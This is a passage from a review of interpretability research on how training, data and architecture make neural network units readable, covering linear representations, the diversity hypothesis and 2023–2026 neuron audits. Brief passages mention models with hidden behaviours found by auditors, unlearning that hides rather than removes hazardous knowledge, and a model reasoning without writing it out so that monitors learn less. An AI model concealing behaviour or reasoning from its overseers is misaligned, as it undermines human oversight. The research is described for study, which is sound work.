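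*On the specialization of neural modules* derives exact training dynamics for deep linear networks on a family of data sets that each have a systematic solution. Ordinary networks never learned that solution under gradient descent, but networks divided into suitable modules could. Giving a network readable inputs isn't enough to make it learn systematically either. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) reports that image-generating networks given separate factors as inputs mixed them more at each layer and relied on memorised training examples. The networks did learn to combine the factors when the architecture or the training data forced each factor into a form that matched the image.

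Ren and Sutherland are more optimistic in *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics*. They show that compositional mappings have the shortest descriptions among one-to-one mappings. For example, a code for ten colours and ten shapes needs 20 entries if each colour and each shape has its own symbol, but 100 if every combination does. They argue that gradient descent usually favours simple mappings, which partly explains why some networks generalise to new combinations without special training. But a short description only helps if training favours it over the alternatives, and in the example of red circles and blue squares, nothing in the data pushes gradient descent to ignore shape.

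### Simple for a network, familiar to a person

In these results, a solution can count as simple because training reaches it quickly or because it needs only small weights. These two criteria can conflict. In modular addition, networks memorise the training examples first, but the wave-based solution needs smaller weights.

A solution can be simple in either sense without being familiar to people. Most people immediately understand "the number of ones is odd", yet this was the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a finding, from work on rules of this kind, that transformers' bias towards simple functions is strong enough to make them fail on some noisy data sets.

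The waves are simple for the network to use but unfamiliar to people. Nanda and colleagues' transformer received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 1 comes after 0. One of the five frequencies it used was 14, which places consecutive numbers about 45 degrees apart on a circle. The numbers next to 0 on that circle are 8 and 105.

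## What the structure of the data contributes

The circles that networks learn in modular addition come from the task, because numbers that wrap around have the structure of a circle. Other data get their structure from whatever produced them. A text depends on its language, subject and author's purpose, and a photograph depends on the objects in front of the camera. If a network can't predict well without encoding these causes, and people have names for them, then training on the data should favour readable representations. There is better evidence that networks encode the causes than that people will recognise what the networks encode.

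### How prediction can force a network to encode a cause

Suppose a hidden switch controls a sequence of letters. When the switch is on, each letter is A with probability 0.9 and otherwise B. When it is off, the probability of A is 0.2. The switch is equally likely to be on or off, and it never changes.

If the first letter is A, the probability that the switch is on rises to 0.82, and the probability that the next letter is A is 0.77. If the first letter is B, these probabilities are 0.11 and 0.28. In general, if q is the probability that the switch is on, the best prediction for A is

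p = 0.2 + 0.7q.

Anyone who knows p can calculate q, so a network that predicts perfectly must carry information about the switch, even though its only input is the letters. It can track q through the log odds that the switch is on, adding 1.50 for each A and subtracting 2.08 for each B.

The argument covers only causes that affect the predictions. The network would learn nothing about a second switch that had no influence on the letters. The argument also doesn't establish how the network stores the information, which could be in one neuron or spread over hundreds.

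### Why concepts become directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation of why language models encode many concepts as directions. It starts from the model's last step. The model turns the context x into a list of numbers f(x), and each token y has its own list g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), so

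ln [p(king | x) / p(queen | x)] = f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)).

If the odds of a male word over a female one are the same for royalty as for everyone else in contexts that don't reveal anyone's gender, then g(man) − g(woman) and g(king) − g(queen) have the same product with f(x) in every such context. The two differences therefore agree in every direction spanned by the vectors f(x) for these contexts, so gender has a single direction there.

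Equal odds are a strong assumption because they hold if the concepts are statistically independent, but concepts in real text often occur together. Jiang and colleagues therefore give a second argument, based on contexts that make a concept's value clear. If the context shows that the ruler is a woman, the probability of "king" should be nearly 0. That probability can approach 0 only as the difference between the scores for "queen" and "king" grows without limit, so training keeps lengthening the vectors, and gradient descent determines their direction.

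Let Δ be the difference between the vectors of two tokens that differ only in gender, and let f₁ and f₀ be the representations of a context that implies "male" and one that implies "female". The relevant part of the loss is

exp(−Δ · f₁) + exp(Δ · f₀).

With f₁ = (1, 0) and f₀ = (0, −1), the loss becomes exp(−Δ₁) + exp(−Δ₂), where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two coordinates of Δ. Suppose the difference for king and queen starts at (3, 0) and the one for man and woman starts at (0, 3). These vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. It would be 1 if they pointed the same way. With very small steps, a coordinate that starts at 3 grows as ln(t + e³) and one that starts at 0 grows as ln(t + 1), where t is the training time. The similarity reaches 0.94 at time 10 and 0.999 at time 100. Because the loss is the same for both pairs, their differences end up pointing the same way wherever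 they start.

Jiang and colleagues proved this for one concept at a time, with the contexts' representations fixed. Another theorem allows those representations to be trained too, but assumes that all the vectors start perpendicular to one another and equal in length. Simulations suggest that the result holds more widely. In data generated from three to seven yes-or-no concepts with random dependencies, the average similarity between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. In the language model LLaMA-2, the differences between paired tokens were only partly aligned for the same concept and nearly perpendicular for different concepts.

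This is a good explanation of readable directions in a model's last layer, where the output depends on dot products of vectors. It doesn't explain readable individual neurons, since rotating f and g together leaves every dot product unchanged. It also assumes that the next token reveals the value of every concept, which real tokens rarely do.

### What prediction identifies, and what it leaves mixed

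A cause is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine how the network represents it. Locatello and colleagues' theorem showed that unlabelled data alone can't identify independent factors. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, obtained a positive but weaker result for next-token prediction. They assume that hidden concepts with discrete values, related to one another in any way, generate both the context and the next token. Their main conditions are:

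- The model has learned the correct probability of every next token.
- The tokens' output vectors differ in enough directions to fill the space of representations.
- The context and the next token together almost determine the value of every concept.
- Replacing one of a chosen set of tokens with another changes the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

Under these conditions, the last layer's representation is approximately

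f(x) ≈ A × [log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b,

where each cᵢ is one possible combination of values for all the concepts, A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed list of numbers. In the example of the switch, the list would have two entries, the log probabilities of "on" and "off".

The theorem doesn't require A to be simple, so it identifies the representation only "up to a linear map", and each number in f(x) can be a mixture of all the entries in the list. A layer with one neuron for quotations and another for French fits this description, and so does the layer from the first section, in which both neurons responded to both. The list can also have far more entries than f(x) has dimensions. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have over a billion. When the combinations outnumber the dimensions, A has to discard some of the information in the list.

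A researcher with labels can undo much of the mixing. If two contexts differ in one concept, the theorem implies that a weighted sum of the activations can distinguish them. Liu and colleagues tested this with 27 concepts in Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models. They compared the direction in which the activations of a labelled pair differed with the direction a trained classifier used. As the theory predicts, the two directions matched for the same concept and mostly did not match for different concepts.

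The results were worse without labels. Liu and colleagues trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on Pythia models and looked for the learned feature that best tracked each concept's probability. For all four, the average correlation stayed below 0.8, where 1 would mean perfect recovery. They leave a general method of unmixing to future work.

They describe the hidden concepts as human-interpretable, but the proof never uses this. It treats the concepts as discrete variables, and would also apply to causes nobody has thought of.

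### Separate causes in separate directions

A linear map can mix causes thoroughly or keep them apart. Training kept them apart in Shai and colleagues' transformers, which compressed five hidden processes into about 10 dimensions. Three of the processes had three possible outputs each and two had four, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. Each combination was a separate token with an arbitrary number, so the network had to learn from the sequences alone that token 347, for example, had five parts.

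In a transformer with 120 numbers per token, about 100 directions accounted for 95% of the variation in activity before training, and 11 did afterwards. Tracking all combinations of the processes' states jointly should take 135 by the same measure. A linear decoder could also recover the state of each process accurately.

A small number of dimensions doesn't prove that each process has its own, so Shai and colleagues varied the outputs of one process while holding the other four fixed, and recorded the directions along which the activity changed. If the processes shared many directions, the number of directions for each process would add up to much more than the number for all five together. The sum was 14, against 12 for all five together, so the overlap was small. The separation was already present in the embedding table, before the first layer.

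When the processes are independent, separate and joint tracking give equally good predictions, so the loss doesn't favour either. Models still consistently learn separate tracking, which is evidence that training favours readable directions. Shai and colleagues used no weight decay, so a penalty on large weights can't explain this result.

The preference also appeared early in training on data where separate tracking made predictions less accurate. Shai and colleagues created such data by replacing some tokens with random ones, which links the processes. If one part of a token is implausible given the history of its process, the whole token is more likely to be noise, so its other four parts are weaker evidence about their own processes. A network that tracks each process separately can't make full use of this. With 20% of tokens replaced, the transformers stayed close to the separate solution.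 They moved further from it later in training only when more tokens were replaced.

Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a summary forward, matched this result only in part. Their activity was also closer to the separate solution than to the joint one, but in larger recurrent networks it no longer dropped off sharply after 10 dimensions.

Each process occupies a plane, and a context's position in that plane encodes how likely the process is to be in each of its states. A researcher who looks for single directions with one meaning each could find the right plane and still misread it. Nobody has a list of the processes in ordinary text, and Shai and colleagues say that finding such subspaces without a list will need new tools.

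### How varied the data have to be

The diversity hypothesis in *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton and colleagues, 2020) is that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level. If the data are narrow enough, a network can predict well by memorising, without learning features that work in new situations. With more varied data, it usually has to learn such features, provided they matter for the task.

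The idea came from an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates each level at random from the same few kinds of object. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, the researchers found features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws. They confirmed the buzzsaw feature by editing the weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels by hitting a buzzsaw, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the figure to 32.2%, so the feature wasn't the agent's only means of detecting them.

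The other layers were much harder to interpret. Early layers seemed to have memorised colour patterns, and later ones mixed objects in ways the researchers couldn't decipher. This fits the hypothesis, because CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has only a few visual patterns and simple rules.

To test the hypothesis, Hilton and colleagues trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged eight features of each agent without being told how many levels it had seen. The table shows the average ratings and the agents' average results.

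| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed over 99% of the levels they had trained on, so the difference didn't show in their training performance. The ratings were noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from other clues, and they stopped rating once the trend looked clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". In their follow-up, giving the objects randomly generated appearances didn't make the features easier to visualise, perhaps because the agent could still win with simple visual shortcuts.

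In a later study of CoinRun, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) trained networks to predict the game's reward from two successive frames. The reward is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise. One network's squared error was 0.046, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average. Yet even when the character and coin were both in view, a linear decoder for the distance between them at best halved the error of guessing the average distance. When Filan edited frames so that the character jumped up to a coin above it, the predicted reward fell from about 10 to 0.15. The network had apparently learned what reaching the coin usually looks like. These results count against the hypothesis if distance is the feature the task calls for. But predicting the reward may have required little information about distance, and the training data may have included too few ways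 of reaching the coin.

A more controlled study separates variety from quantity. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers to report two properties, such as colour and shape, and controlled which combinations appeared in training. They wanted to know when the representation of an image becomes a sum of one vector for each property. If it does, then

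blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle,

and a network can handle a combination it has never seen. They proved that if the vectors add up exactly and are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each value are enough to classify all the rest.

Networks didn't learn this structure from so few combinations. Uselis and colleagues found three stages:

- With under about 10% of the combinations, the features didn't reliably distinguish even the individual properties.
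- With 25% to 75%, a linear classifier trained on all the combinations could recover both properties, but the representation was not yet close to a sum.
- With more than 75%, sums explained over 80% of the variation, and the vectors for different properties were nearly perpendicular. Accuracy on unseen combinations exceeded 90% on most of the data sets.

Adding more images of the same combinations didn't have this effect. With four times as many images, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80 percentage points lower than on familiar ones. In the earlier example of red circles and blue squares, more red circles would likewise never show that colour and shape can vary separately.

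The study supports the claim that variety matters, with a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. However, it wasn't designed to test the diversity hypothesis, and its classifiers were trained on human labels for both properties. The result also raises a concern about real data, because most adjective-noun pairs never occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images.

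### Whether different learners converge

If the data determine what a network encodes, networks trained on data from the same world should develop similar representations. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, according to which models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even when one processes images and another text. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, some summaries of the world, such as "tree" or "temperature", are so useful for predicting other things that most capable learners, including people, will find them.

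Some convergence follows from algebra. Suppose two language models of the same width give identical probabilities for every next token. For each pair of tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) in the first model and f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀)) in the second. Take as many pairs as there are dimensions, and put the differences between token vectors into the columns of two matrices, L and M. Then Lᵀf(x) = Mᵀf′(x), and if M is invertible,

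f′(x) = (Mᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x).

Each model's last layer is then a linear function of the other's, whether or not the data have causes that people can name. But a linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, so inputs that are close together in one model may be far apart in the other. Braun and colleagues' elephant-shaped representations are an extreme case. The stronger claim, that the same inputs are close together in both models, requires some further bias in training, such as a preference for small weights or resistance to noise.

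The evidence in earlier sections is mixed. Hundreds of networks trained on modular addition formed the same kind of disc, and image classifiers with different architectures learned many of the same imperceptible patterns. But the random seed strongly affected how well Locatello and colleagues' models separated the factors, and Godfrey and colleagues joined two classifiers more successfully with a linear map than by matching their neurons one to one.

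The training objective matters too. Uselis and colleagues tested whether large pretrained image models represent a pair of properties as the sum of a vector for each. CLIP, which learns from images and captions, did best on colour, while DINOv2, which learns from images alone, did best on shape, size and orientation. Both models encode real properties of the images, but they make different ones easy to read. Overall, there is fairly good evidence that networks' representations agree up to a linear map, but only weak evidence that networks converge on the same neurons or the same most prominent features.

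### Real features without human names

Even if all networks learned the same features, that wouldn't make the features understandable to people. Photographs contain real patterns that people can't perceive, and researchers still disagree about whether a person can describe them.

Another example is the agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels, which seems to have memorised how much time was left in each level, using background objects as landmarks. In those levels, background objects do indicate how close the coin is, so the features reflected the data the agent was trained on. But the raters marked features down for responding to the background, because it shouldn't matter in the game.

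The natural abstraction hypothesis would close this gap if people and networks needed the same summaries. That is most plausible when they do similar tasks with similar data. A language model predicts text that people wrote, so encoding distinctions that people make, such as singular and plural, should help it predict. Familiar concepts are less likely in a network that predicts protein shapes or market prices, even if it encodes the true causes.

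Data may also help explain why networks with random weights can look readable, as Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in many of their tests on Pythia models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. One possible reason is that text is full of recognisable patterns, and a random network passes some of them on. A readable feature may then describe the input rather than anything the network learned.

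### The text on which researchers test explanations

The choice of data also affects how readable a finished network appears. In the November 2026 post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters responds to the findings by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues that most neurons have one describable function, accepting that the work is careful but asking which prompts and documents it used. One purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, where explanations that work on familiar text may fail. To test an explanation, testingthewaters proposes checking whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

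Testingthewaters suggests several harder kinds of text:

- sequences from a newly invented random process, which the model has to work out from the prompt
- strings of random words
- rare tokens that are known to cause strange behaviour
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards

The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that the descriptions of neurons fail on such text. Filan's reward networks show why this is worth testing. On ordinary frames, describing one of these networks as a detector for reaching the coin would have predicted its output well. On images of random pixels, the same network predicted average rewards of 40 to 70, although the largest reward in its training data was 10.

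## How interpretable ordinary trained networks turn out to be

Some parts of ordinary training tie features to individual neurons, while others mix features together. Researchers can see the net effect by checking how many neurons in a trained network a person can describe. Published estimates range from almost none in 2023 to about nine in ten in 2026, but the studies used different models and tools.

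### The low scores of 2023

In 2023, OpenAI used a language model to explain neurons' activations and then predict them from the explanations. By the project's loosest measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. That year, Anthropic rated neurons in a small one-layer language model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

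A neuron can get a low interpretability score because of a limitation in the tool used to explain it. Cammarata gives the example of the Titanic neuron, to which one tool attributed several unrelated functions. In many of those cases the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

Tools also improved quickly. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the descriptions cheaply, and they scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. For the neuron that adds "John" to the output, the published description doesn't mention "John".

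### Retraining an old image network

Researchers did much of the early work on circuits in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. One of the best-known polysemantic neurons, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, also came from an image model. Cammarata blames the last layer's poor interpretability on the architecture, which left the later layers too little room for their features, and on weak tools, which made the problem look worse. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer design changes that help deep layers learn better, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

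Better tools can't fully explain why the newer networks are more readable, because the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it today. The architecture therefore has a large effect on how readable the network becomes. It's less clear that training favours readability itself. The architectural changes were meant to improve learning, so the new networks may fit the data better. In that case the readable solutions would have a lower loss, which would be enough to explain why gradient descent finds them.

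Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars of every kind, where a larger one had separate neurons for many specific cars. If a shortage of neurons caused arbitrary packing, the smallest networks should instead have combined the most unrelated things. The basic toy model of superposition couldn't have shown this broadening, because its features were independent and didn't belong to broader categories. When Elhage and colleagues gave toy models correlated features, they found that the networks could merge them when capacity was short.

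In the essay, Cammarata also withdraws a well-known piece of evidence. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit that shows this kind of storage.

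This leaves room for superposition elsewhere in a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least in a well-trained transformer close to its full capacity. Linsefors gives four reasons:

- Overlap everywhere would create too much noise from interference.
- The stream has a much greater need for compression.
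- Correcting the errors caused by overlap is probably not worth the cost.
- A method that splits a model's weights into parts, known as VPD, found fewer active MLP parts than there are neurons.

If Linsefors is right, interpreting the residual stream could require sparse autoencoders even though the neurons are readable without them. The argument relies partly on work with toy models, and the number of parts depends on how VPD divides the weights.

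### What counts as one job

Cammarata's main estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, often with minor related ones. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

These figures are for poles, and a neuron can have two. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main job in 81% of two-pole neurons. Even then, the two jobs may be unrelated. The toy network that stored two unrelated features in opposite directions of a single dimension would score 100% on this measure, although it is a standard example of superposition.

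How polysemantic a neuron appears also depends heavily on what a rater accepts as related. Cammarata thinks most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training that are related to what it already detects. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but a rater who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call them unrelated.

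Cammarata argues that the grouping isn't arbitrary. Knowing one of the neuron's concepts suggests where to look for the others, which wouldn't be true if they were grouped at random. This makes the neuron easier to study. But predicting when it will activate still requires knowing about all the branches, so a neuron can be orderly in this sense and still need a long description.

The estimate also depends on the threshold for weak activations. The essay acknowledges this and treats 90% as a rough guide. Cammarata examined some sets more closely, counting only strong activations, and found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small. The group inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

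Such a study needs to guard against raters who find a connection between any two things. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. One such test would include fake neurons, each made by combining the strongest examples of two real ones. If raters often gave the fakes a single job too, the 90% figure would mean much less.

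### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron's output defines its role more narrowly than the inputs that activate it do. In current language models, a neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Many different inputs may activate the neuron, but they can change only the size and sign of what it adds.

Shone and Dunlap interpreted these directions and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, contrary to an older worry that each layer represents information in its own way.

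Because the 1% covers only what a neuron does at once, a neuron could add one concept in one passage and an unrelated one, with the opposite sign, in another without counting towards it. The measure also reveals little about why the model used the concept. "John" is a single output whether the subject is a password cracker or a Gospel, but someone monitoring the model for signs of hacking would want to know which.

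The same direction may not always have the same effect, either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's activity to change its behaviour. The vector steered the model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered well for one task but steered for an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the results show only that such effects are possible, and ordinary neurons may not behave this way. But neurons activate at many strengths and thousands of them write to the stream together, so labelling each neuron's direction might not be enough to predict their combined effect.

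### Removing weak activations

Tigges and colleagues tested neurons in ways that depend less on anyone's idea of a single concept. They named three findings that would have counted against neurons as a unit of analysis:

- Individual neurons rarely have an identifiable role, so that only groups or directions make sense.
- A neuron takes extreme values on such a wide range of inputs that no short description covers them.
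- Descriptions are too vague to predict when, and how strongly, a neuron activates.

Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, this is a rise of 0.058, which would lower the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.5% to 12.8%. Although the average rise is small, errors on a few tokens could still be large.

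inneratom-ai then asked how many neurons other models need for the same 2.9% rise. The group tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen of them were dense, meaning that every token uses every neuron. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token still rose.

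| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for one token. Reading their descriptions at one per second would take 79 hours, so a person who understood every neuron in such a model could still be unable to follow how it processes a sentence.

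The share of active neurons kept in the original test also depends on whether the test includes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the original rule kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

Some concentration of activity exists before training. Each neuron in these models multiplies two weighted sums, after passing one of them through a smooth relative of the ReLU. With random weights, the two sums are roughly independent and normally distributed. Even without the smooth function, the largest 7.8% of such products would account for about 62% of the total squared activation. After a random rotation of the layer, the activations would be close to normally distributed, and the figure would be about 38%.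 So the architecture alone makes the neurons a sparser basis than random directions. Researchers would have to compare the figure for a trained network with the untrained one to find out how much training adds.

### Selective neurons and the router

Neurons in a mixture of experts can also seem more specialised than they are, because the router sorts tokens before any expert neuron processes them. If a router sent only place names to one expert, every neuron in that expert would seem to specialise in place names, even one that responded to all of them alike.

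inneratom-ai called a neuron selective if its strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens. Expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two models, the group replaced the router's sorting with k-means, a standard method of grouping similar data points, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent tidiness in those models therefore came from the sorting. The group hasn't repeated the test on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. The high figures for dense models such as Qwen3-32B can't have this cause, since they have no router.

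### Predicting what a neuron does

Tigges and colleagues looked for each neuron's roles by tracing which earlier neurons drive its activation and which later ones use its output, then grouping these small circuits into what they call modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Some other neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

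The descriptions passed a harder test than telling the right passages from random text. Using only the description of a neuron, a language model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that was vague or only fit a list of examples would be unlikely to work so well on new text. The test covers the top of the neuron's range, and the researchers found that stronger activations were both easier to describe precisely and more important to the model. Most of a neuron's effect on later layers came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

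These tests are good evidence that the descriptions capture something true about the neurons, at least on familiar kinds of text. Results might still be worse on invented sequences or attempts to get round safeguards.

### Features in random networks

To see how much of a readability score comes from learning, Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to trained and random networks, using the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several others:

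- models with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- models with the same random weights but the trained embeddings
- the original models before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random list of numbers each time a token appeared

For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation and then used it to judge which highlighted tokens had activated the feature. In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, while the control scored close to chance. Unlike the control, the random models always start with the same list of numbers for a given token. That consistency seems to be enough to produce features a person can label, such as one that responds to a particular word.

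The features of trained and random models did differ in how abstract they were. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if those layers encode ideas that many words can express. In random models the entropy was generally lower, and the features didn't become more complex with depth.

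Some comparisons do separate trained from random models. Small random models scored relatively badly, and Anthropic's 2023 study found that the scores also separated trained from random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues cite a chess study that used sparse autoencoders and found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They suggest that language differs from board games because its concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words.

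Heap and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders, not neurons, so none of this shows that the neuron results of 2026 are illusory. A test based on the model's loss is also harder to pass by accident, because a random network makes no useful predictions for the experiment to damage. This safeguard doesn't apply to labels based on a neuron's strongest activations.

### Better training or better tools

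Which baseline is fair depends on the claim.

| Compare the trained neurons with | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| The same architecture with random weights | Training created readable structure that wasn't already in the text or the architecture |
| Random directions in the same layer | Features line up with neurons |
| Other networks with equal loss | Training has a pull towards readable solutions |
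| The same neurons, examined with older tools | The tools have improved |

Studies have long disagreed about whether neurons are more interpretable than random directions, meaning random combinations of neurons. The forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues in which the neurons of vision models seemed no more interpretable than random directions. Network Dissection later counted matches with labelled concepts and found a clear advantage for AlexNet's neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline for language models. Any advantage neurons have over random directions would most likely come from the activation function.

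Without a comparison to other networks of equal loss, we can't tell from the 90% figure whether training favours readable neurons. This might not matter to a developer, because ordinary training would produce readable neurons either way, but it would matter to someone designing a new training method, who needs to know what must stay the same for the neurons to remain readable.

The jump from 1.7% to 90% is poor evidence about training for a different reason. The two figures come from different language models, methods and definitions of interpretability. Applying 2026 tools to 2023 models would show how much of the gap comes from the tools. For now, the retrained InceptionV1 better supports the claim that changing the training conditions can change the result, while the language-model studies are better evidence that researchers had underestimated how much of a network a person can interpret.

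### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

Neurons are useful for some practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them without extra training or labels, choosing neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it.

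Explaining a whole behaviour is harder, because many neurons contribute to it. In their first post, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still interpret them individually. Arora and colleagues found circuits of neurons as sparse as circuits of sparse autoencoder features, but even a simple choice of verb involved far too many connections between neurons for a person to interpret.

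A network may also do some computation that no list of features captures. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes this case. It separates the modest claim that networks represent many things as directions from the much stronger claim that directions account for everything a network does. The researcher later wrote that the title should have been more confident. Evidence that most neurons have a describable role supports the modest claim but doesn't establish the stronger one, because good descriptions of each part may not explain the whole.

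Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete explanations of models. Google DeepMind's team has replaced ambitious reverse-engineering with work on specific safety problems and frequent checks of progress (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Lindsey, of Anthropic's team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

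That decision came less than two months after Cammarata argued in an essay that the outlook was far better than feared. It doesn't settle how interpretable neurons are, since it was partly a response to urgency. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from reading what a model writes. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy tools that monitor a model's internal activations.

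## Penalties and activation functions that encourage single-purpose units

Developers can encourage readable neurons directly by adding a term to the loss or changing the activation function, rather than relying on ordinary training to produce them. Many of these methods push units to be active less often, but a unit that is rarely active can still have more than one meaning.

### Penalising activity

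The simplest method charges the network for activity. With an L1 activation penalty, the loss becomes

total loss = task loss + λ Σᵢ |aᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the next layer needs a signal of strength 1, and weight decay limits the sum of its squared weights on two neurons to 1. One neuron can send the signal with an activation of 1 and a weight of 1. If two neurons contribute equally, each weight is 0.71, so each activation must also be 0.71. The L1 penalty on activations is 1 for the single neuron and 1.41 for the pair. As with weights, a penalty on the sum of squared activations wouldn't favour either.

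This result depends on the limit on the weights. If both weights could be 1, two activations of 0.5 would be enough, and the L1 penalty would be 1 whether the network used one unit or two. With no limit, the network could avoid nearly all of the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the weights that multiply it.

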